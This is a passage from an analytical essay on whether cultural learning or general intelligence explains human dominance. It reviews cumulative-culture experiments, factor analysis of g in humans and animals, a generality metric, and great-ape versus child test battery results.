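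François Osiurak and colleagues repeated the experiment in Lyon and concluded instead that people's own reasoning about physical objects is important for improving technology. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Scores on the ten pairs were again unrelated to wheel speed. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and participants who wrote better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

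That criticism seems fair, but the better theories are not clear evidence that individuals reasoned better. Everyone in Gothenburg except the first person in each chain had inherited a theory, so the theories may have improved through copying, as the wheels did. Theories and wheels also both tended to improve along the chain, which could make them correlated even if neither caused the other.

Participants did think as they improved the wheel. In the Gothenburg version, each weight had 12 possible positions, which makes 20,736 settings, and a chain could try only 25 of them. Högberg and colleagues report that people mostly chose sensible positions, as if they already had some idea of how weights behave. The experiment is good evidence that gradual improvement doesn't require a correct theory, at least when each attempt produces an immediate and exact measure of success.

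Outside the laboratory, too, people follow useful practices without knowing why they work. Women in Fiji share taboos against eating certain sea creatures during pregnancy. The taboos protect them from poisoning, but the women give quite different explanations for them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide that people remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. Someone who skipped a step because the food tasted fine would be making a reasonable inference, but would slowly poison their family.

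Understanding why a technique works is probably more useful when the technique is new or conditions change. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports an experiment in which people who had never made a basket built and improved baskets, apparently by predicting the effects of their actions. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that someone who loses access to the usual materials may need to know why a technique worked in order to adapt it. On this evidence, people can maintain and gradually refine a technology with little understanding, but understanding makes it easier to invent one or to use it in a new habitat. The second role matters because humans have moved into so many habitats.

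### Abilities that culture may have built

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich think natural selection gave people special abilities for learning from others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that people acquire some of those abilities through culture, including imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others think and want). She compares them to reading. Learning to read changes how the brain works, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a special inborn capacity for reading. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), a review of a book by Henrich, is sympathetic to his general view that culture, not individual intelligence, lets humans dominate other animals. Heyes disagrees with him about where the ability to take part in culture comes from.

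Babies' imitation of facial expressions is puzzling because they can't see their own faces. Heyes suggests that babies learn to connect the feeling of making an expression with the sight of it when adults copy them or when they look in mirrors. If so, newborns shouldn't be able to imitate. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported that they had tested 106 infants four times during their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation. Andrew Meltzoff and others reanalysed the data and argued that the infants had copied one gesture, sticking out the tongue.

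Deaf Nicaraguan adults got better at predicting mistaken actions as they learned more signs, which fits Heyes's account of mindreading. The apes that looked towards where a deceived person would search are harder for her to explain, since they didn't learn to do so from any ape culture. Heyes thinks simpler processes, such as attention and memory, can explain where the apes looked.

Her theory also has to explain why only humans developed these skills. She proposes that people are born with a more tolerant temperament than other apes, a stronger interest in faces and voices, and more powerful general abilities to learn and remember. So even a theory that attributes imitation and language to culture requires some inborn differences, and the stronger learning and memory closely resemble the greater capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose.

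In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that adults arrange children's surroundings, often without meaning to, so that children can learn a great deal by trying things out. The child of a stone-tool maker grows up among suitable stones, discarded flakes and unfinished tools, and can practise easy parts of the work beside people who know how to do the rest. Children who learn well this way later provide a richer environment for their own children. This process could have begun before people were good at precise imitation or deliberate teaching. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage* similarly argues that trial and error works best within organised opportunities such as apprenticeship.

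Sterelny's account fits part of what anthropologists have observed. In many small societies, children practise with toy versions of adult tools, while their elders discourage questions and rarely explain anything. But *The cultural niche* also reports that children experiment little beyond what they need to master adult skills. Sterelny gives the child's own exploration a larger role, so experimentation and memory matter more in his account than they would if children simply copied.

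### A rival to the nine abilities, or a case for two of them?

The cultural view conflicts with the idea that individual reasoning explains human dominance, but it is compatible with the idea that some of Carlsmith's nine abilities explain it, since his list includes learning and communication. "Of course, intelligence is important for human adaptation," Boyd says in *Can technology improve even though people* (2019), but he adds that it is not enough. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich says that natural selection specifically favoured the human capacity for culture, and that this capacity was not a by-product of intelligence. He thinks language developed gradually as part of the same process.

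Supporters of the cognitive niche theory reply that culture can only store and spread what individuals discover. On this view, learning and communication make planning, deduction and explanation more valuable but don't replace them. The kayak keel example supports both sides to some extent, because Reimer understood the problem but the hunters who found the solution did so by accident.

In one passage, Boyd and his co-authors make a much stronger claim, that people who combine techniques from several successful teachers could develop complex tools without any intelligence beyond what it takes to recognise success. If that were true, social learning would come close to explaining dominance on its own, because it could work in a species whose other abilities were like an ape's. But all their evidence comes from people, who also have the other abilities. Even on their account, a learner has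 to remember a long procedure accurately and judge who is doing well. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that a new improvement would never spread if everyone simply followed the majority, so the way people choose whom to copy also matters.

Cooperation seems necessary too. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that cumulative culture developed among foragers who lived and worked with unrelated people and often moved between camps.

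Boyd and his co-authors also argue from comparisons between species. Chimpanzees can solve problems that monkeys can't, and monkeys are much smarter than opossums, but none of these animals has anything like the human range. Boyd and his co-authors see a sharp break only between human cultural learning and that of other animals. This is weak evidence, because humans also seem to differ sharply from other species in language and in reasoning about relations, and we can't tell from a single dominant species which of these differences mattered.

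The cultural view is most convincing about changes within our own species, such as the growth of human control since the 1850s, which was too fast to be explained by changes in inborn abilities. It explains less fully why humans dominate and chimpanzees do not. Even chimpanzees raised by people do not acquire human culture, so something about their minds or motives must prevent it.

Culture and inborn ability may also be hard to separate over longer periods. Henrich thinks the brain tripled in size over the last two million years because people had more and more knowledge to acquire and store. If so, the greater capacity that Cantlon and Piantadosi treat as a cause of culture is also one of its effects. They accept that each drove the other, but they think greater capacity started the process, whereas Henrich thinks culture drove most of the growth in capacity.

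## Do the abilities rise and fall together?

If people with good memories also tend to reason well, perhaps memory and reasoning depend on the same thing. Psychologists have studied this idea for over a century by giving the same people many different tests and measuring how closely the scores correlate. More recently, researchers have done the same with mice, birds, monkeys and apes. The results bear on whether Carlsmith's nine abilities are really one, but they are easy to overinterpret without knowing how the statistics work.

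### How factor analysis finds *g*

Factor analysis starts from correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that each person's score on one predicts their score on the other exactly, and 0 means that it gives no help. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test has two parts:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

Both the score and *g* are scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. Each test's loading measures how strongly its scores depend on *g*. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only that test requires. The specific parts of different tests are uncorrelated, so two tests correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.6 correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. *g* accounts for the square of the loading, also 36%, of the variance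 in each test.

Researchers know the correlations and have to infer the loadings from them. Suppose that vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.54 and with maze-solving at 0.45, and that arithmetic correlates with maze-solving at 0.30. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for mazes reproduce all three figures. This is weak evidence for the model, because three loadings could be adjusted to match only three correlations. With ten tests, ten loadings have to match 45 correlations, and there may be no set of loadings that does.

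In people, *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variance in test scores, according to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40–60%, but for the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. This differs slightly from *g* because it includes some of what is specific to each test. Even when five tests are completely unrelated, their first component accounts for 20% of the variance. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.2, it accounts for 36%, while *g* in the one-factor model accounts for only 20%. Most animal studies use few tests, so their percentages can be similar to human ones even when the correlations between tests are much weaker.

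A single factor does not fully describe human scores, because similar tests correlate more closely than *g* alone would predict. John Carroll analysed over 460 data sets and arranged abilities in a hierarchy. Many psychologists now accept a version called the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has narrow abilities at the bottom, broader ones in the middle and *g* at the top. The best-known broad abilities are fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, and crystallised intelligence, the ability to use knowledge and skills already learned. On one account, people use fluid intelligence to build up crystallised intelligence.

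*Executive functions* are control processes closely related to *g*: working memory, inhibition (holding back an automatic response) and shifting attention. Working memory correlates with *g* at 0.72 on average, and some researchers think the two are indistinguishable. Burkart and her co-authors disagree, because controlling attention is not the same as drawing a logical conclusion.

Little of this evidence bears directly on Carlsmith's nine abilities. Intelligence tests measure memory and deduction, but they rarely ask anyone to design an experiment or cooperate with a stranger. The positive manifold is among the best-established findings in psychology, but nobody has established it for all nine abilities.

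### The same correlations without a general ability

A single factor can fit the scores perfectly even if no single ability contributes to all of them. Suppose memory, attention and speed are unrelated, and three tests each depend equally on two of them. The first test needs memory and attention, the second attention and speed, and the third speed and memory. Any two tests then share one process and correlate at 0.5. One factor with loadings of about 0.71 reproduces all the correlations, even though no process affects all three tests.

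Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap* theory holds that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, and that some processes, especially executive ones, are needed for a great many tests. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) explain in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that, under this theory, a weakness in one of these widely needed processes acts as a bottleneck. For example, someone who cannot keep the question in mind will do badly at both arithmetic and analogies, even if they understand numbers and relations well.

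Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains, they borrowed their mathematics from ecology, where it describes populations that affect one another's growth. Each ability grows partly by itself and partly because others are growing. Knowing more words helps a child to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child to guess what new words mean. In a simplified version with two abilities, growth stops when

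x1 = K1 + 0.5·x2

x2 = K2 + 0.5·x1

Here x1 and x2 are the final levels of the two abilities, and K1 and K2 are the levels they would reach without each other's help. If K1 and K2 are both 1, both abilities settle at 2. If K1 rises to 2, the abilities settle at about 3.3 and 2.7. The second ability improves by a third even though K2 hasn't changed.

If K1 and K2 vary independently and by similar amounts across a population, the final levels will still correlate at 0.8. Reducing the help from 0.5 to about 0.19 would produce the correlation of 0.36 from the first example. Anyone who analysed only the final levels would find a *g*, even though the model contains no general ability.

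Measuring the same people more than once can help separate these theories. If mutualism is right, people who are ahead in vocabulary now should gain more in reasoning later, and vice versa. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports this pattern in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. The mutualism model fitted the changes better than *g*-factor theory or the investment account. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Both results support mutualism, but neither study altered anyone's vocabulary to see whether reasoning changed too. A stimulating home or school could also produce this pattern by helping children who were ahead in one ability catch up in the other.

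The positive manifold is therefore compatible with a shared capacity, overlapping processes and abilities that strengthen one another. By itself, it cannot settle the dispute over whether humans have more of one capacity or many abilities reinforced each other.

### Correlated abilities within animal species

The most consistent evidence for something like *g* in animals comes from mice. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks and found that mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly. Across several such experiments the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance, and the better learners also had better working memory. If these figures are for principal components, they imply an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.2 to 0.3. In *A Modular Mind?* (2012), Amici, Barney and colleagues object that the supposedly diverse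 tasks in mouse studies are basically all spatial, in which case some correlation is to be expected.

The evidence from monkeys is weaker. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 22 cotton-top tamarins 11 tasks, from telling numbers apart to grabbing a swinging raisin. The tasks' loadings on a general factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. The highest was for a task in which a monkey had to stop searching where it had found food five times. On average, the factor accounted for about 13% of the variance in performance on a task, a third of the usual human figure.

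All 11 loadings were positive, but they had to be, because the method calculates each one as the square root of a share of variance. Better evidence is that the monkeys' estimated general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better in 64.5% of comparisons. Only about 2% of simulations with random scores produced a result that good.

Whether a general factor appears can depend on which tasks researchers choose. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and tested 31 of them on nine tasks. The first factor accounted for 24% of the variance, which was no better than chance. The team then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks and found that 14 produced a significant factor, accounting for 28–35% of the variance. Researchers who had used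 only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

Some of the tasks hardly measured a stable ability. In two of them, chicks had to learn which of two colours marked a hidden mealworm. These tasks differed only in the colours used, yet scores on them correlated at −0.07. The study also had a selection problem, because only 31 of the 200 chicks were willing to complete all 290 trials.

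Flaim and Blaisdell ran into similar difficulties with 22 pigeons aged 1 to 18. When they included a test of reaction time, they found two components, and the tasks did not all load positively on either one. Without that test, every measure loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for about 45% of the variance. They left the test out because, with pigeons, they could not separate the time taken to decide from the time taken to peck. But only four measures remained, two of them from the same memory task, and the task of learning pairs of pictures loaded at only 0.16 to 0.25. I would not call this good evidence for a general ability.

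Results from wild animals also conflict. *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate* describes a general factor in Western Australian magpies, among which females with higher scores reproduced more successfully. It also describes other studies in which scores on different tasks did not correlate.

*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations from animal studies and found an average of 0.185, which is weak support for general intelligence. If five tasks all correlate at 0.185, the first principal component still accounts for 35% of the variance. This helps explain why *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that animal studies attribute 30–60% of the variance to a general factor.

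### Noisy tests and executive functions

Weak correlations may reflect bad measurement instead of separate abilities. The *reliability* of a test is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between individuals. The rest is noise, such as the effect of a chick being frightened on the morning of the test. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.5, but half the variance in each test is noise, the scores will correlate at only 0.25.

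Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, dealt with this problem by giving the same 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo a set of tasks every two weeks for 18 months. In one task, a shaken cup rattled, and the ape had to work out that it contained food. In another, the shaken cup was silent, and the ape had to work out that the food was in the other cup. The apes also compared quantities, waited for a larger reward, and were tested on whether they followed a person's gaze to the ceiling.

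Once the team had separated out measurement error, stable differences between individuals accounted for more than 75% of the remaining variance, and an ape that did well in spring usually did well in autumn. Several of the non-social tasks also correlated with one another, while gaze following mostly did not correlate with the others. These correlations might arise because attentive or well-motivated apes do better at everything, and Bohn and his colleagues think it would be premature to conclude that the tasks share cognitive processes. The sample also included four species, with only five orangutans and six gorillas, so the team could not separate differences between individuals from differences between species.

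Executive functions seem a likely source of a general factor because many tasks require them. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) designed nine nonverbal tasks, three each for working memory, inhibition and shifting. They tested 185 children, mostly aged three to five, and 55 chimpanzees. One inhibition task required them to ignore a reward they could see but not reach and choose an opaque container instead.

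The correlations were low to moderate, and tasks meant to measure the same function did not reliably correlate with each other. The team then dropped tasks unsuited to factor analysis. Among participants who had completed all nine tasks, one factor accounted for 16% of the variance in children and 19% in chimpanzees. There were too few chimpanzees to tell whether one factor or two fit their results better.

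The children showed somewhat more sign of a general factor than the chimpanzees did. Most of their correlations were positive, and a model with one factor fitted their scores better than a model that treated every task as separate, which was not true of the chimpanzees. But the factor explained no more of the variance in children than in chimpanzees, and less than half as much as *g* usually does in people. A weak factor in an animal may therefore reflect the tests used as much as the animal's mind. Tests for adults often share a format and rely on reading or arithmetic, which may raise the correlations between them.

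The most detailed study of monkeys points towards separate executive functions. Wen, Malchin and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes*, trained six rhesus monkeys to do four touchscreen tasks in a single session, and recorded 338 sessions. The average correlation between measures was 0.064, and between measures from different tasks it was only 0.024. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the low correlations here, because most of the measures were highly reliable. The team identified four factors: one for shifting and learning, one for updating working memory, and two for different kinds of inhibition. Two monkeys were relatively poor at shifting and memory, three were relatively poor at inhibition, and one was above average on all four tasks.

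Six monkeys are too few to show how these abilities vary among monkeys in general. The many sessions mainly show how each monkey's scores move together from day to day, not whether a monkey that excels at one task excels at others.

### Comparisons between species

Researchers who compare species instead of individuals have found much stronger general factors. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published results on nine types of task from 24 genera of primates (a genus is a group of closely related species). Genera that did well on one type tended to do well on the rest. Amici and her co-authors write that a general factor accounted for about 85% of the variance in these results. Banerjee and colleagues describe the 85% as the share of pairwise comparisons that the factor predicted correctly. Guessing would get 50% right, so the figure is less impressive on this description, but it can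 be compared with the 64.5% that Banerjee and colleagues found for individual tamarins.

Simon Reader and colleagues counted reported cases of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 species, mostly in the wild. One factor accounted for over 65% of the variance, and species that scored highly on it also tended to do well in Deaner's laboratory data. Lefebvre (2013) points out in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* that social and non-social skills did not form separate groups. In 2014 Heitor Fernandes and colleagues reported that primate species differ most on the measures most closely tied to the general factor. They drew largely on the same databases, so their result is not independent confirmation.

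A few kinds of primates contribute a great deal to this pattern. According to Lefebvre, common chimpanzees account for 60% of recorded innovations, and three genera (chimpanzees with bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys) account for 96% of recorded tool use. Scientists study chimpanzees more than most primates, but these genera still stand out after a correction for research effort. The pattern reflects a handful of primates doing many clever things more than a steady rise in every sort of cleverness from species to species.

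Amici and her co-authors tested animals directly and got a different answer. They compared 99 individuals of seven species on 17 tasks involving inhibition, memory, keeping track of moved objects, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. General differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance. Differences that depended on the type of task accounted for another 17%, and individual differences within species for less than 4%, with the rest unexplained. Orangutans did especially well at inhibition and spider monkeys at choosing the right cloth or string. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

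When one species is better at the first task and another at the second, no single ranking can describe both. Reversals like this show that species differ in more than a general ability. They do not show that general ability matters little across all tasks, because Amici's team left out tool use, at which apes excel. Different experimenters also tested different species, which may have created some of the differences, but the team got similar results when it looked only at the three monkey species that one person had tested.

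Even a strong factor across species need not come from one capacity, because separate abilities can evolve together if the same conditions favour them. For example, group living might favour both coordinating with others and understanding relations, and species that live in complex groups would then do well at both.

### Whether *g* is an ability or an abstraction

Burkart and her co-authors reviewed this research and concluded that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. By general intelligence they mean reasoning and flexible behaviour, as opposed to routines like that of a digger wasp measuring a hole for its larva. The wasp has to start again from the beginning whenever something interrupts it.

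Burkart and her colleagues also try to explain how a general ability could evolve. A specialised mechanism solves a recurring problem quickly and efficiently, while general learning is slow, needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy and may lead an animal to learn nothing useful. They propose that young animals learn much of what they need from others, which makes the ability to learn more likely to benefit them. With practice, a learned skill can become as quick and automatic as an inborn one. They call inborn skills of this sort *primary modules* and learned ones *secondary modules*. An animal with many specialised skills was therefore not necessarily born with them.

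In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply that Burkart and her co-authors confuse how cognitive processes work with how scores vary among individuals. They call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and deny that it shows how the mind works or evolved.

People with long arms tend to have long legs and large feet, and one factor for body size would summarise these correlations well, even though arms and feet do different jobs. Similarly, good nutrition or fast nerve signals could improve many specialised mechanisms at once and produce a *g* in a mind made entirely of modules. Banerjee and her colleagues, who believe they found *g* in tamarins, accept this point.

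Factor analysis can also miss a completely general mechanism. If every member of a species had exactly the same working memory and used it for every task, it would contribute nothing to differences in scores.

The critics are right that a factor alone cannot establish a general ability, but in people *g* still predicts success at school and work better than narrower abilities do. Burkart and her co-authors ask for further evidence that a factor found in animals reflects reasoning and flexibility. They say that rodent studies increasingly provide it, while such work on primates and birds has hardly begun. The two sides differ mainly over how much to infer before that work is done.

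### Why correlations within a species do not explain the gap between species

Neither side's answer would tell us what separates humans from apes. Imagine that three apes and three people take the same two tests:

| | Memory | Learning from others |
|---|---|---|
| Ape 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ape 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ape 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 13 |

Within each species the two scores correlate perfectly, so a psychologist who studied either species alone would find a *g* that accounts for all the variation in scores. But the species' averages differ only in learning from others, where they are 2 and 12. The average memory score is 2 in both. So a strong *g* in both apes and people is compatible with the view that one special ability set humans apart.

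The opposite case is also possible. Suppose four apes score (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3) on memory and learning from others, and four people have the same scores with 10 added to each. Within each species, memory doesn't predict learning from others, so there is no *g*. But people lead by the same amount in both, as they might if a single change had improved the whole mind. So the failure to find a general factor in pheasants or monkeys is no evidence against the idea that humans have more of one capacity.

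Analyzing all eight individuals from the second example together would give a correlation of 0.96 between the scores, purely because of the gap between the species. Looking for *g* in a sample that mixes species is therefore risky.

The comparisons by Deaner and Reader are more relevant because they use species averages. But they describe how other primates differ from one another, and humans might have departed from that pattern.

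### Measuring one agent's generality

Because *g* depends on how individuals vary, it makes no sense to ask how much *g* a species has, or how general a single animal is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of generality that needs no population. By this measure, an agent is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty. That level may be low, so an agent that can do all the simple tasks and nothing else is general but not very capable.

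The calculation has four steps.

1. Give each task a difficulty, and plot the agent's rate of success at each difficulty.
2. The area under this curve is the agent's *capability*.
3. Multiply the success rate at each difficulty by the difficulty itself, and call the area under this new curve M. The *spread* is √(2M − capability²).
4. *Generality* is 1 divided by the spread.

M is smallest when all the successes are on the easiest tasks. In that case 2M equals the square of capability, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Successes on hard tasks combined with failures on easy ones make the spread larger. Three made-up agents, facing tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, show how this works:

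| Successes | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| All tasks up to 4, half of those from 4 to 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The agents are equally capable, but a task's difficulty predicts success only for the first. The third might be a specialist that solves every problem of one type and none of another, regardless of difficulty.

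Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 496 people who solved 23 maze puzzles. No single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variance, so an ordinary analysis would have found no dominant general ability. Yet some people were very general, because they solved nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs built to look for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series but missed simple ones that followed other kinds of pattern.

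Ten rats had to tell a new smell from as many as 72 they had already met. Most had low generality, because their success depended little on how many smells they had to remember. This casts some doubt on whether the number of smells is a good measure of difficulty, at least for rats.

The main obstacle to using the measure across species is deciding how to rate difficulty. A nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and finds many of them months later, would easily pass memory tasks that most people would fail. If we rate difficulty by how often people fail, the bird will look like a specialist that passes hard tasks and fails easy ones, but people will look like the specialists if we rate it by how often nutcrackers fail. A fair comparison needs a scale based on the tasks themselves, such as the number of items to remember, though the rats show that even this may not match what an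 animal finds hard.

The measure also does not show how an agent achieves its generality. An animal with fifty separate mechanisms that each worked up to the same difficulty would score as highly as an animal with one mechanism that did everything.

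## Is the human advantage equal across abilities?

To find out where humans outperform apes, researchers have to give both the same problems and compare the gap on each, because correlations within a species cannot show this. In the best-known attempt, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half.

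Herrmann and colleagues wanted to decide between two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should be ahead of apes by about as much on physical problems as on social ones. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which traces most human skills to an early gift for learning from others, predicts that at some age children are no better than apes at physical problems but already much better at social ones. The researchers tested children aged two and a half because children of that age have been talking for about a year but are years away from reading, arithmetic and school.

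### The 2007 results

The tasks make up the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Ten are physical and deal with space, quantities and causes. The other six are social and cover social learning, communication and "theory of mind", which here means only following someone's gaze and working out what they are trying to do. In most tasks, a person hid a reward under one of two or three cups, and the child or ape chose a cup. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. None of the participants had seen the tests before.

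On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got 68% right and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children got 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results strongly supported the cultural hypothesis and gave no support to the general one.

The individual tasks are less tidy. These are the percentages correct on nine of them:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
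|---|---|---|---|
| *Social* | | | |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Using a person's cue to find food | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Seeing what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| Pointing out the right cup to a person | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| *Physical* | | | |
| Choosing the cup that rattles (noise) | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Following a reward when cups swap places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Choosing the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
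| Adding a hidden amount to another | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Raking in a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |

All three species were about equally good at pointing, so children did not lead on every social task. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees tied on average, but children did better on four of the ten, chimpanzees did better on three, and the other three showed no clear difference.

One small task strongly affects the social average. The social score is the mean of three scales, and the social learning scale is a single task with three trials, so 3 of the 35 social trials count for a third of the score. Children led chimpanzees by 76 points on that task, which accounts for about 25 points of the 39-point gap in social scores. Without it, the scores would be about 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees, a gap of 20 points.

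The tie on physical problems depends just as much on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without that trial, children score about 73% and chimpanzees 67%. With both tasks removed, children lead on both social and physical problems, though still by more on the social ones. The contrast between a large social lead and no physical lead therefore comes from two tasks with four trials in total.

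There is a case for keeping both tasks, because copying a solution is what children are good at, according to the cultural hypothesis. In one of the problems, described in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, a person showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers followed the example, while the apes tried to bite the tube open or break it. This is good evidence that toddlers copy and apes mostly don't, but weaker evidence that toddlers have an advantage in social thinking generally.

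### An advantage in grasping hidden causes?

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that their results may reflect a human advantage in inferring unseen causes, with other people's goals and beliefs being just one kind of unseen cause. Three of the physical tasks on which children did better were about causes, and in all three the child had to make a judgement before touching anything. One was the noise task, the same kind of shaken-cup problem that Bohn and colleagues used. In another, a reward hidden under a board made the board tilt. On this explanation, the special ability would not be social and would be close to the one Penn and colleagues proposed.

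This explains the noise task better than the cultural hypothesis does. It explains the largest gap in the study less well, since a child can copy someone opening a tube without inferring anything hidden. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that understanding of hidden causes may have evolved for dealing with other minds and only later spread to objects, but the scores don't show which came first.

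### The same tests in lemurs and ravens

If the battery measures general intelligence at all, animals with small brains should do badly on it. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave it to three species of lemur, including the grey mouse lemur, which has a brain of 1.6 cubic centimetres. A chimpanzee's brain is about 230 times as large. The researchers compared the lemurs with the apes from the 2007 study and with baboons and long-tailed macaques that another team had tested.

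The seven species did not differ reliably in the social domain. Apes did better than most of the lemurs in the physical domain, mainly because they were better at keeping track of objects in space. The only reliable difference on quantities was that chimpanzees did better than ring-tailed lemurs. Lemurs chose correctly in 71–84% of trials when they had to work out what a person was trying to do. This was about the same as the children's success rate and well above the chimpanzees' 59%.

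Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age, omitting the stick task. The ravens did worse than the apes on spatial tasks, slightly worse on causal and communication tasks, and about equally well on the rest. They did as well at four months as at sixteen. Their weakness on spatial tasks is odd, because ravens hide food and have to find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food.

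On this evidence, brain size is a poor predictor of an animal's score on the battery, except perhaps on spatial tasks. Equal scores often don't mean equal abilities, so this is a less serious problem for the capacity view than it would otherwise be.

An animal may solve a problem in a simpler way than the designers intended. In the task that lemurs did so well on, a person reached repeatedly towards the cup with the food. Fichtel and colleagues point out that a lemur could succeed by going to the place where the hand was moving, without any idea of what the person wanted. (Why the apes did not do the same is a puzzle.)

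A task can also be too easy or too hard to separate the species. Some fish and insects can tell larger amounts from smaller ones, so that task may measure a skill that most animals have and few need to improve. Other tasks may be too hard for lemurs. None copied the demonstrated solution, and only one of more than 50 used the stick. Those tasks involve shaking a tube or handling a stick, and lemurs have clumsy hands, so their low scores may reflect dexterity more than intelligence. Lemurs do learn from one another in other experiments.

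The battery also records only an animal's first few attempts, so it mostly misses how quickly the animal improves. Two species may both score 60% at first, but one may reach 90% after twenty more trials while the other needs a thousand. As the odd-one-out experiments showed, speed of learning is one of the largest differences between children and other animals. Fichtel and colleagues recommend continuing each test until the animal reaches a set standard, such as 80% correct.

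Other tests do show a link between performance and brain size. Fichtel and colleagues mention a study in which seven primate species, again including chimpanzees and ring-tailed lemurs, played a simple game against a competitive human. Species with larger brains did better, so the lemur results are better evidence about the test battery than about lemurs' minds.

### Guessing

An animal that picks cups at random still gets some food. By the usual chance levels, one that guessed throughout would score about 40% on the physical tasks but less than 20% on the social ones, because several social tasks can't be solved by luck. Raw scores are therefore misleading, because lucky guesses narrow the range of physical scores across species and can make an animal that isn't trying look moderately competent.

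A rough correction assumes that the animal either knows the answer or guesses:

share known = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Guessing would score 50% on the noise task, so correcting for chance lowers the children's score from 85% to 70% and the chimpanzees' from 61% to 22%, which widens the children's lead from 24 points to 48. If we apply the correction to every task and again leave out the stick and the copying task, children lead by roughly 10 points on physical tasks and 29 on social ones. Their lead is still about three times as large on social tasks, so guessing did not create the pattern.

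Animals may also concentrate less when guessing succeeds often enough. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task when experimenters raised the number of hiding places from two to nine, which cut the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 11%.

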